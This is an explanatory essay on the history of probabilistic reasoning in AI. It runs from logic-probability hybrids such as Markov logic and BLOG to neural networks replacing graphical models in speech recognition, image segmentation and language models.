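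The best-known count for AI as a whole is *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), which tracks the rise and fall of words in papers. Hao also charted how many papers mentioned each of five methods, and describes "steady competition" among them through the 1990s and 2000s. That description doesn't fit the article's conclusion that each decade had a reigning technique, with Bayesian networks reigning in the 1990s. The chart may also understate graphical models as a whole, because it has separate lines for Bayesian networks and "Markov methods", and hidden Markov models are graphical models too.

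The chart may also misdate many papers. Hao used the AI section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, and acknowledges that it holds only a fraction of each year's work. Around 2013, the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference uploaded its old proceedings there, going back to 1985. Hao doesn't explain how the analysis dated papers, but says that the section goes back only to 1993, which suggests that the analysis used upload dates. If so, it counts hundreds of papers from the early years of Bayesian networks as work from 2013, and the chart understates interest in these networks in the 1990s and overstates it in 2013. Correcting the dates probably wouldn't remove the long decline of "logic", but the chart is weak evidence about how popular graphical models were at their height.

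Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, used a much larger sample of 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022. They grouped topics that often appear together into themes, then rated how developed each theme was and how closely it connected with the others. They classed expert systems as "declining" in all seven periods. But a theme that combined reasoning, logic programming and software agents was among the most developed and central from 1995 to 2004, then dropped out. On this evidence, logic remained important in AI research for well over a decade after Pearl's book.

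Belfiore and colleagues' sample probably favours machine learning, because they searched for papers mentioning "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science". A paper on theorem proving might mention none of these. Their label "declining" is also slightly misleading, because it means that a theme scored low on both measures, not that fewer papers dealt with it. They attribute the decline of expert systems to a move towards "probabilistic AI", but none of their eight recurring themes is named after Bayesian networks or graphical models.

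*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025, so it shows what came later but not how logic declined or when graphical models peaked. Its 20 highest-ranked topics include neither logic nor Bayesian networks nor graphical models. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of that year's total. Researchers use keywords to mark what they consider new or distinctive about a paper, so keyword counts may miss methods that have become routine. A paper on language models seldom lists "maximum likelihood" as a keyword, even though most language models learn from text by maximizing the likelihood of each next word, as IBM's trigram model did.

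## Attempts to combine first-order logic with probability, 1964 to 2019

Well before Pearl's networks, researchers were trying to build a single language that could state a rule once for every house and also represent that it holds 95% of the time. First-order logic can do only the first, and a Bayesian network has to repeat the rule for each house. Other researchers thought a combined language was unnecessary because, in their view, probability theory already contained logic.

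### Does probability extend logic?

People who hold this view usually cite the physicist Richard Cox, who asked in 1946 what requirements any sensible method of reasoning about uncertain sentences must meet. He thought, for example, that logically equivalent sentences should be equally plausible, that the plausibility of "not A" should depend only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" should depend only on that of B and that of A given B. Cox argued that the scores from any method meeting such requirements can be converted into numbers that obey the laws of probability, even if the method scores plausibility from 0 to 100 or on some less familiar scale.

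E. T. Jaynes, another physicist, called probability theory "extended logic" and its laws "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. Shafer, the co-inventor of belief functions, rejects Cox's requirement that a plausibility be a single number. Halpern questions the technical requirement that plausibilities lie infinitely close together, which no problem with a finite number of possible worlds can meet.

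Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoids both assumptions. His four requirements each preserve some feature of propositional logic. Rewriting a sentence in an equivalent form must not change its plausibility, and neither must defining a new symbol or adding irrelevant information. And if A entails B but B doesn't entail A, then A must be less plausible than B. Van Horn proves that the plausibility of A, given premises X, must then correspond to

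P(A | X) = (number of worlds where A and X are both true) / (number of worlds where X is true).

Suppose the premises are that a burglary always sets off the alarm and that the alarm is sounding. Two of the four possible worlds fit these premises, and one of them contains a burglary, so its probability is 1/2. Getting any other figure requires more premises. For example, one could introduce ten new sentences and add the premises that exactly one of them is true and that there is a burglary exactly when the first is true. The probability of a burglary is then 1/10. Under the theorem, people therefore still have to choose the numbers, but they must state their choice in the premises, where others can see it.

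Cox's and Van Horn's results both concern propositional logic. David Chapman, who did AI research in the 1980s, makes this limitation his main argument against Jaynes in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, part of the online book Meaningness. In propositional logic, "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" are three unrelated basic sentences, so the last doesn't follow from the others, and assigning them probabilities doesn't supply the missing connection.

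Chapman admits that people get by without quantifiers in simple cases. They take P(boojum | snark) = 0.4 to mean that any snark (a monster from Lewis Carroll) has a 40% chance of also being a boojum, because both words obviously describe the same creature. But P(monster | cave) = 0.7 involves a cave, a monster and presumably a person in danger, and the reader has to work out how they are related because the formula doesn't specify it.

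Chapman's hardest example involves reasoning from particular facts to a general rule. Suppose we believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests then indicate, each with 99% probability, that Arthur is Edward's father and that Harold is too, and Arthur and Harold are almost certainly different animals. We should now be less sure of the rule, but if we treat it as just another basic sentence, nothing connects it with the tests, so we can't calculate how much less sure to be.

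In a 2016 blog post, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a defender of Jaynes reports finding no specific problem in Chapman's essay that probability can't handle, and mostly blames notation and the ambiguity of English. Van Horn concedes more in a later essay, *Why Not Extend Predicate Logic?*, where he accepts that probability extends only propositional logic but thinks this is enough. If there are finitely many objects and each has a name, grounding turns every first-order sentence into a propositional one. People also make only a finite number of observations, each with limited precision. For infinite domains, he follows Jaynes's policy of solving a finite version first, then seeing how the answer changes as the number of objects grows.

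Chapman is right about what Cox proved, and Jaynes's "of any kind" goes too far. But the example of Edward's fathers doesn't show that probability is useless for first-order sentences. There are finitely many ways to assign fathers to a million vertebrates. Once each assignment has a probability, conditioning on the evidence determines how far to lower our confidence in the general rule. The hard part is choosing so many probabilities sensibly, especially when the number of objects is infinite.

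### Weights for first-order worlds

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 how to assign probabilities to first-order sentences. Suppose every object has a name, such as a number. Gaifman required the probability that some object has a property to be the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n objects has it, as n grows:

P(∃x F(x)) = lim P(F(1) or F(2) or … or F(n)).

The probabilities of sentences without quantifiers then determine the probabilities of all other sentences. But infinitely many sentences without quantifiers still need probabilities, and Gaifman's theory doesn't provide them.

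Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed in 1986 to attach probabilities to only a few sentences. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.7, and the sentence "if it rains, the match is off" has a probability of 0.9. The probability that it rains and the match goes ahead is then 0.1, so the probability that it rains and the match is off is 0.6. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it doesn't rain, and neither statement determines whether the match is off in that case. The probability that the match is off can therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Nilsson suggested choosing the distribution that spreads probability most evenly, which gives 0.75. A Bayesian network always gives a single probability, because its author has to fill in every probability table.

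Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* distinguishes two meanings that "probability" can have in a first-order language. "More than 75% of birds fly" is about the proportion of birds that fly in a single world. "The probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" is about the total weight of the worlds in which one particular bird flies. Halpern defines both meanings precisely and combines them in one language. Even in that language, someone who knows the proportion of birds that fly can't deduce a probability for Tweety without a further assumption, such as that Tweety is a typical bird.

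These languages are even harder to reason in than first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any conclusion that follows from first-order premises, but Martín Abadi and Halpern proved that this is no longer true once probabilities are added (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When the probabilities are proportions of objects, a language with only properties, such as "is a bird", is still manageable, but adding a single relation between two objects, such as "is the father of", makes reasoning drastically harder. In *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) obtain the same lower bounds on difficulty for small parts of Halpern's languages that don't allow adding or multiplying probabilities, so removing the arithmetic doesn't help.

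### Carnap and the white swans

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to work out how far any evidence supports any hypothesis. One option is to give every complete description of the world the same weight, as Van Horn's formula does when there are no premises. Under this weighting, someone who has seen 1,000 white swans should still give the next one only a 50% chance of being white, because half of the worlds that begin with 1,000 white swans continue with another white one. Carnap rejected this as a decision "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Van Horn replies that experience matters once the premises include some connection between one swan and the next.

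Carnap's preferred method amounts to assuming that swans are white with some unknown probability θ, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After k white swans in a row, the probability that the next n are all white is

(k + 1) / (k + n + 1).

After 1,000 white swans, the probability that the next one is white is 99.9%. The probability that the next thousand are all white is about 50%, and for the next million it is 0.1%. If there are infinitely many swans, the probability that all of them are white is 0, both before anyone has seen a swan and after any number of white ones.

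According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap got round this by arguing that to confirm a law is to confirm that its next instance will hold. That is often enough in practice. An engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without deciding whether the same law holds throughout an infinite universe. But physicists seem to believe some universal laws, and in 1966 Jaakko Hintikka suggested a way to give them a probability above 0.

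The simplest fix is to reserve some probability for the law in advance. If "all swans are white" starts with a probability of 10%, and the other 90% is spread evenly over θ as before, the same 1,000 white swans raise the law's probability to 99.1%. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) generalizes this result. It shows that evidence can confirm universal laws if the probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition and, roughly, if every sentence that could be true starts with a probability above 0. It also proves that a distribution meeting both conditions exists.

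### Reasoning without knowing every consequence

All these theories give probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a sentence can't be less probable than something that entails it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A person who hasn't looked up the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

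Building the perfect reasoner is also impossible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic that was expressive enough for science and that a learning machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how badly these aims conflict. It starts with Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 theory, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula that defined those probabilities would also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. The probabilities therefore can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed. Requiring certainty only about what is provable makes some distributions definable, but still not computable. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the distribution that can confirm universal laws has no computable approximation either.

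Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead let the reasoner be wrong for a while. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable program proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines efficient traders as programs that run in polynomial time.

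Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits, about one in ten will be a 7. A trader who sells one share for each digit therefore collects 30 cents and pays out an average of 10 cents per share, so the profits grow forever. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents.

Or suppose the reasoner repeatedly prices shares in "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" at 80 cents each. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.60 and pays out at most $1, so the reasoner must learn that the two claims exclude each other. It can learn this before it has time to run the programs.

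The same team proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Its algorithm keeps a growing list of possible trading programs and each day searches for prices that their combined trades can't exploit. In the limit, its probabilities obey the usual laws. But there is no useful guarantee of how long this takes, and the algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computation. The team calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Still, it shows that a program can have sensible probabilities about mathematics without already knowing all the answers, which the older theories had ruled out.

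### Markov logic

For practical work, researchers mostly settled for a finite list of known objects. The most widely used language of this kind is Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos presented in 2006. Each first-order rule has a weight, and a world that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. A program first grounds the rules by making a copy for every object or combination of objects. The probability of a world is then

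P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

where w₁ is the weight of the first rule, n₁ is the number of its copies that are true in that world, and so on. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1.

Suppose the only rule is "smokers get cancer", written Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x), with a weight of 1.5, and the only person is Anna. The rule then has a single copy, which is false only if Anna smokes and doesn't have cancer.

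| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | exp(1.5 × true copies) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| no | yes | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| yes | yes | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.069 |

If we learn that Anna smokes, only the last two rows remain, and the probability of cancer is 4.48/5.48, or about 0.82. With a weight of 5, it would be 0.993. As the weight approaches infinity, the probability of the last row approaches 0, so Anna's smoking makes cancer certain, as in first-order logic.

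A weight is not a probability, and it can have side effects. In the table, the rule lowers the probability that Anna smokes from 0.5 to 0.38, because it penalises one of the two worlds in which she smokes. A modeller can correct this by adding "x smokes" as another weighted sentence. In practice, programs usually learn all the weights together from data.

Markov logic can also handle contradictions like the one about Opus the penguin. Suppose "birds fly" has a weight of 1.5 and "penguins don't fly" a weight of 4. Opus must break one of the rules, and the probability that he flies is only 0.08. The probability that Tweety the canary flies is still 0.82. Researchers used Markov logic to classify linked web pages, predict which proteins interact and extract facts from text. These tasks all involve many related objects and rules with exceptions.

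*Unifying Logic and Probability* raises the serious objection that weights learned in one population don't carry over to a population of another size. For example, suppose the rule "if there is an epidemic, x is ill" again has a weight of 1.5, and we know nothing about anyone's health. In a village with one resident, the table above still applies, with "epidemic" in place of "smokes", so the probability of an epidemic is 38%. Each extra resident multiplies the odds by 0.61, because one more person might break the rule by staying healthy during an epidemic. The probability of an epidemic falls to 0.7% with ten residents and is practically 0 in a city.

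Adding a weight in favour of epidemics could correct this, but the village and the city would need different weights. In a Bayesian network, the probability of an epidemic has its own table, and residents whose health is unknown don't affect the result, just as Mary's unknown phone call didn't.

Defenders of Markov logic reply that modellers can remove the problem by normalising the rules one by one, as in a Bayesian network. They add that the problem is milder in practice than it sounds, because the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects. For example, a person in a city doesn't have a thousand times as many friends as a person in a village. This limits the problem for rules about friends, but not for the epidemic, which affects every resident directly.

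### When the objects themselves are uncertain

Researchers who preferred Bayesian networks wrote rules for generating them. In one of Russell's examples, the alarm at house h depends on whether h is burgled and whether an earthquake hits its region. Given a list of houses and regions, a program can use this one rule to build the whole network. Markov logic normally needs such a list too.

Often nobody knows how many objects there are. A radar operator, for example, has to work out the number of aircraft from blips on a screen. Two blips could come from the same aircraft at different times, and some come from no aircraft at all. In 2005, Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG (short for Bayesian logic), a language for problems like this. A BLOG model has rules for how many objects exist as well as rules for their properties. Russell calls such models open-universe models.

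Suppose there are one, two or three regions, each with up to four houses. To generate a world, the program first picks the number of regions. For each region, it picks whether there is an earthquake and how many houses there are. For each house, it picks whether there is a burglary and whether the alarm sounds. The probability of the world is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

A house has four possible states, so a region with up to four houses has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possible states. The model therefore assigns a definite probability to each of 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds. If the number of regions had no upper limit, there would be infinitely many worlds, which BLOG can also handle. BLOG comes much closer to what Chapman asked for than a fixed network does.

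### Citations and earthquakes

In 2002, according to Russell, the research database CiteSeer listed more than 120 different books by Russell and Norvig. They had written one textbook together, but people had cited it in many ways, often with mistakes, and CiteSeer treated the variants as separate books. Hanna Pasula, Russell and colleagues wrote an open-universe model of how citations are produced. In the model, researchers have names and write papers, papers have titles, and people who cite a paper sometimes get the name or title wrong. Given the citations, the program infers the most probable set of papers.

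On four standard test sets, this model made two to three times fewer errors than CiteSeer, without needing labeled examples. It also parsed each citation more accurately when the same paper was cited many times. If one citation is ambiguous about where the title ends, clearer citations of the same paper can show where it does.

Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth developed NET-VISA to detect earthquakes and explosions in data from the body that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Seismic stations report signals, 90% of which are false alarms, and the number of events is unknown. The model describes where earthquakes tend to happen, how their waves travel, and how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and distance. Since a secret test could take place anywhere, the model assumes that explosions are equally likely everywhere.

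The monitoring body's automated bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 seismic events in 2009 with magnitudes between 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%, or about 4,400 fewer. Comparisons with dense regional networks of seismometers suggest that NET-VISA also finds up to 50% more real events than the final bulletins, which expert analysts have checked. NET-VISA placed North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 within a kilometre of the tunnel entrance.

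By 2015 the monitoring body had announced plans to deploy NET-VISA. In 2018 it began giving analysts NET-VISA's results to supplement those of its older software.

Russell helped build both systems and reports both results, so his account isn't independent. But a nuclear monitoring agency had good reason to check the claims before using NET-VISA. The system is strong evidence that a hand-built probabilistic model can beat long-established software when the physics is well understood. It is weaker evidence for BLOG as a general-purpose language, because NET-VISA's builders had to write a special inference algorithm for it.

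### Programs as probability models

Probabilistic programming takes the same idea further by using an ordinary programming language. The modeller writes a program that makes random choices, and each possible run represents a possible world. Avi Pfeffer's IBAL was the first significant language of this kind. Church, which Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008, interested cognitive scientists as a way to model human learning.

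In one of Russell's examples, a program rolls three dice. Suppose we know that the total is 13 and want the probability that the second die is even. Of the 216 possible runs, 21 give a total of 13, and the second die is even in 12 of those, so the answer is 12/21, or about 57%. The modeller writes only the few lines that roll the dice, and the inference software is supposed to compute the probability, for this program or any other.

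The simplest general method is to run the program many times and discard the runs that don't fit the evidence. This works for the dice, where about one run in ten has the right total. With twenty independent pieces of evidence that each match one run in ten, only one run in 10²⁰ would match them all.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste. It starts from a world that fits the evidence and makes a series of small random changes, favouring more probable worlds. The fraction of time it spends in worlds where a sentence is true approaches the probability of that sentence, provided that small changes can lead from any possible world to any other. The dice example fails this condition if the program changes one die at a time, because every change spoils the total of 13 and the program never leaves its starting world. A programmer can fix this by making the program change two dice together,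 but that requires understanding the particular problem, which the general method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Slow inference was still the main obstacle in 2015. Russell wrote that generic inference for BLOG and other first-order languages "remains too slow", and that most real applications needed a specially designed way of choosing the sampler's changes. Compiling the model made some BLOG programs more than 100 times faster, but this doesn't help when the sampler is stuck.

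Some later languages gave up generality to gain speed. Stan, which appeared in 2012 and became popular with statisticians, requires a fixed number of unknowns with continuous values, so its software can use calculus to choose which values to try next. But Stan lacks BLOG's main attraction, which was that a user could declare the number of aircraft unknown and leave the rest to the software.

### Grounding and lifted inference

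A one-line rule may be impossible to use once it is grounded. The rule "a friend of a friend is a friend" involves three people, so grounding it for 1,000 people produces 1,000³ copies, or a billion. The copies form a network full of loops, the kind for which exact inference is slowest.

Before we know anything about individuals, every pair of people is equally likely to be friends, so a program that treats each pair separately repeats the same calculation. Lifted inference, which David Poole proposed in 2003, does the calculation once for a whole group of interchangeable objects.

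Suppose that anyone with a friend who smokes also smokes:

∀x ∀y (Smokes(x) ∧ Friend(x, y) ⇒ Smokes(y)).

For ten people there are 10 basic sentences about smoking and 100 about friendship (counting each direction separately, and allowing people to be their own friends). That makes 2¹¹⁰ possible worlds. To count the worlds where the rule holds, it isn't necessary to know who smokes, only how many people do. If k of n people smoke, the rule forbids friendships from the k smokers to the n − k non-smokers and leaves every other friendship open. The number of worlds is therefore the sum, for k from 0 to n, of

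C(n, k) × 2^(n² − k(n − k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k smokers. For ten people, this sum has 11 terms. For a million people it has about a million terms, where grounding would produce a trillion copies of the rule. Much the same trick works when the rule has a weight, as in Markov logic.

By 2014 Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues had proved that something similar is possible for every sentence with at most two logical variables, like x and y here, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of objects. In 2015 Van den Broeck, Paul Beame and two others proved that this can't be extended to all sentences with three variables, unless a large class of counting problems is much easier than researchers expect. Many ordinary rules, including the one about friends of friends, need three variables.

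Researchers have since extended the two-variable result to statements about numbers, such as "everyone has exactly two friends". By 2025, they had also extended it to some rules that first-order logic can't express, such as that a relation contains no cycles.

Real data makes lifted inference harder because it distinguishes individuals from one another. Learning that Ann smokes divides people into only a few more groups. But an arbitrary list of who is friends with whom, which social network data usually includes, can leave no two people interchangeable, and then lifted inference may be no faster than grounding.

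Even with fast inference, someone would have had to write the rules. Programs could learn the weights in Markov logic or the probabilities in a BLOG model from data, but learning new rules and relations was much harder. Methods from inductive logic programming helped with small problems, but Russell wrote in 2015 that little was known about how to make such learning feasible in general. A new application therefore usually began, as PATHFINDER had, with an expert deciding what the model should contain.

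## Neural networks replace hand-built graphical models, 2012 to 2022

From about 2012, engineers found that they often didn't need an expert to design the model. Instead, they trained large neural networks on examples, adjusting millions of numerical weights in small steps to reduce the error. In speech recognition and image segmentation, for example, researchers first combined a neural network with a graphical model and later removed the graphical model.

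### Speech recognition

A hidden Markov model needs the probability of each sound given the hidden state. Until about 2010, most recognizers got it by fitting a mixture of bell curves to each state's sounds. A neural network does the reverse and estimates the probability of each state given the sound, but Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state).

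Suppose a network assigns a sound equal probabilities of being a vowel or a consonant, but vowels make up only 40% of speech. Dividing each probability by how common that class is gives 0.5/0.4 for a vowel and 0.5/0.6 for a consonant, so the sound is evidence for a vowel by 3 to 2.

In 2011, researchers at Microsoft made this substitution in a recognizer for telephone conversations. The system was otherwise unchanged and trained on the same 309 hours of speech, but its word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) points out that these hybrids kept the hidden Markov model, the hand-made pronunciation dictionary and the separate language model.

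The next step was to train a single network to turn sound into text, which researchers call end-to-end recognition. This is difficult mainly because a recording has far more time steps than letters, and nobody has marked which letter belongs to which step. Alex Graves and colleagues had published one solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in 2006. At each step the network outputs a letter or a blank, and the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. For example, "s, blank, e, e, blank, e" becomes "see". During training, the program adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, much like summing over the hidden states of a Markov model.

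CTC assumes that, given the sound, the output at each step is independent of the outputs at other steps. This can cause spelling mistakes. Suppose the network can't tell whether a speaker said "their" or "there", so it gives "i" and "r" equal probability as the fourth letter, and "r" and "e" equal probability as the fifth. Half the probability then goes to "theie" and "ther".

Later designs removed this assumption. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that used all the letters it had already produced to choose the next one. It was still less accurate than Google's best hybrid system, but two years later an improved version was more accurate.

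| Test | Best system with a hidden Markov model | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Google voice search, 2015 | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Google voice search, 2017 | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Google dictation, 2017 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Telephone conversations, by 2023 | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings, by 2023 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings, by 2023 | 4.9% | 3.7% |

The figures are percentages of words wrong. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reports those for 2017, from a network trained on 15 million transcribed utterances. The 2015 network had already dropped the independence assumption, but that wasn't enough. Chiu and colleagues reduced errors on voice search from 9.2% to 5.6% through a series of changes. The largest single gain, from 6.7% to 5.8%, came from training the network to minimise the expected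 number of wrong words as well as to maximise likelihood. The last 0.2 points came from adding a separate language model that counted sequences of five words, a direct descendant of IBM's trigrams.

End-to-end speech recognizers could also be much smaller than the systems they replaced. By 2020 Google had one of 0.18 gigabytes that ran on a phone. *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model* compares it with a conventional server system of about 87 gigabytes, most of it a language model. With the same delay, the phone model made 8% fewer errors.

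Conventional speech recognizers still had advantages in 2023. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that end-to-end networks did worse when transcribed speech was scarce, struggled with rare words, and usually needed far more passes through the training data. An engineer adapting a conventional recognizer for hospital use could swap in a medical language model, which was harder to do with an end-to-end network.

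Hidden Markov models have since disappeared from the leading speech recognition systems whose designs are public. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 speech recognizers as of March 2026, and its breakdown of the open ones has no category for hidden Markov models. The best system got 5.42% of words wrong on average.

CTC's independence assumption is unrealistic, but CTC is still common because a network runs much faster when it doesn't have to wait for its own previous letter. The best CTC system ranked 34th, with 7.40% of words wrong, but transcribed about five times as fast as the leader. IBM, where Jelinek's group had worked, chose CTC for a small recognizer in September 2026. According to *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026), adding a large language model makes recognizers more accurate but also bigger and slower.

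### Image segmentation

Segmentation means labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to, such as "cat" or "sofa". Neural networks were good at detecting that a picture contained a cat but poor at tracing its outline, because they repeatedly shrink the image as they process it. In *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2014) fixed the outlines with a graphical model and called the combined system DeepLab.

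The graphical model was a conditional random field (CRF), an undirected model that gives the probability of a set of labels given some observed data. Unlike a hidden Markov model, it doesn't model how the data arose. In DeepLab, the probability of a complete labelling x of the image is proportional to exp(−E(x)), where

E(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first sum runs over pixels. Each θᵢ is −log of the probability that the neural network gives to that pixel's label. The second sum runs over pairs of pixels and is a penalty for giving them different labels:

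θᵢⱼ = w₁ exp(−d²/2σ₁² − c²/2σ₂²) + w₂ exp(−d²/2σ₃²).

Here d is the distance between the two pixels and c is the difference in their colours. The penalty is zero if the pixels have the same label. Otherwise, it is largest when they are close together and similar in colour.

Suppose the network gives one pixel a 90% chance of being cat and its neighbour only 40%, with sofa as the only alternative. If the penalty for different labels is 1, the four possible labellings have these weights:

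| First pixel | Second pixel | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.360 |
| cat | sofa | 0.9 × 0.6 × e⁻¹ = 0.199 |
| sofa | cat | 0.1 × 0.4 × e⁻¹ = 0.015 |
| sofa | sofa | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.060 |

The second pixel is cat in the first and third rows, which have 59% of the total weight, so the CRF has changed the pixel's most likely label from sofa to cat. The penalty is much smaller where the colour changes sharply, so the boundary between cat and sofa tends to fall there.

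DeepLab's CRF linked every pixel to every other, which made exact inference infeasible. The program instead used an approximation that updates each pixel's probabilities in turn, given the current probabilities of the others. This took about half a second per image. People had written the formula that contained the CRF's knowledge. The team fixed two of the formula's five parameters in advance and chose the other three by testing values on 100 images.

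The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union. For cats, it is the number of pixels that both the program and a human labelled "cat", divided by the number that at least one of them labelled "cat". The figures below are averages over 21 classes on the same set of validation images.

| DeepLab version | Without CRF | With CRF |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 62.25% | 67.64% |
| 2016 | 76.35% | 77.69% |
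| 2017 | 79.77% | not used |

The CRF added more than 5 points in 2014 but only 1.3 in 2016, when the team switched to a deeper network. *DeepLab* (2016) reports that the deeper network without a CRF was almost as accurate along object boundaries as the old network with one. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, dropped the CRF and still beat the previous version by 2 points. They mainly credit a better way of combining information from different scales and better tuning of the network's internal normalisation. Because they changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show whether a CRF would still have helped. In 2018 the team added a small neural component to sharpen object boundaries, as the CRF had done. *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2018) reports record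 scores on two standard tests.

The 2014 system correctly assumed that nearby pixels of similar colour usually belong together. This rule helped a weak network a lot but a stronger one much less, presumably because the stronger network had already learned the rule and many of its exceptions, such as the stripes on a cat.

### What language models kept and what they dropped

Language models took the change furthest. An autoregressive language model gives the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) from the tokens before it, and multiplies these to get the probability of a whole text. Pearl started from the same chain rule in 1986, but then kept only a few parents for each node. A language model skips that step, so it is a Bayesian network in which every earlier token is a parent of each later one. The network's structure therefore assumes no independence between tokens. *RNADE*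 (2013) makes this point about such factorizations in general, remarking that a model of this kind "says nothing about the distribution in itself".

IBM's trigram model was the same network with most of the arrows missing, since each word had only two parents. A model with all the arrows can connect "were" with "dogs" in "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", which a trigram model can't. But its probability tables would be too large to store. With 50,000 possible tokens, the table for the third token alone would need 2.5 billion rows, one for each pair of earlier tokens. A neural network replaces the tables with one function that uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one phrase also affects its predictions for similar phrases.

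Much of the older probability theory survived. Developers still train language models mainly by maximum likelihood, at least in the first and longest stage. Programs also generate text the way they sample from a Bayesian network, drawing the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this ancestral sampling. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so the probabilities of all complete texts do too. In a CRF, the weights of the labellings need not add up to 1, so the program has to rescale them all together.

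Neural networks did not keep the independence assumptions of graphical models, or most of what designers used to put into a model by hand. People who build language models still make choices that affect what the model learns, such as the training text and the layout of the network. But nobody can find a particular claim about the world in those choices and dispute it, as a doctor could dispute an arrow in PATHFINDER.

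### Why a later word is hard to condition on

Missing arrows also made inference faster. Suppose a language model gives these invented probabilities for three-word sentences that begin with "Ann":

| Second word | P(second word) | P("milk" comes third) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| drank | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| bought | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| spilled | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The model produces the second column in one pass, and that column is all we need to continue "Ann …". But suppose we know that the third word is "milk" and want the second. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "spilled" is its product in the last column divided by the column's total. That is 0.06/0.15, or 40%, up from 10%. To calculate this, the program had to use the model to find the probability of "milk" after every possible second word.

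With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, filling one gap in a text by trying every possibility takes 50,000 trials, and filling two takes 2.5 billion. Twenty gaps take about 10⁹⁴ trials, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Van den Broeck (2025) also points out in *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*. If each word depended only on the one before, variable elimination could handle the same 20 gaps in about 50 billion steps, which a modern computer can do quickly. When every word depends on all the earlier ones, there is no general shortcut. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) draw the same conclusion in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* about filling gaps in text and other tasks that constrain what comes later.

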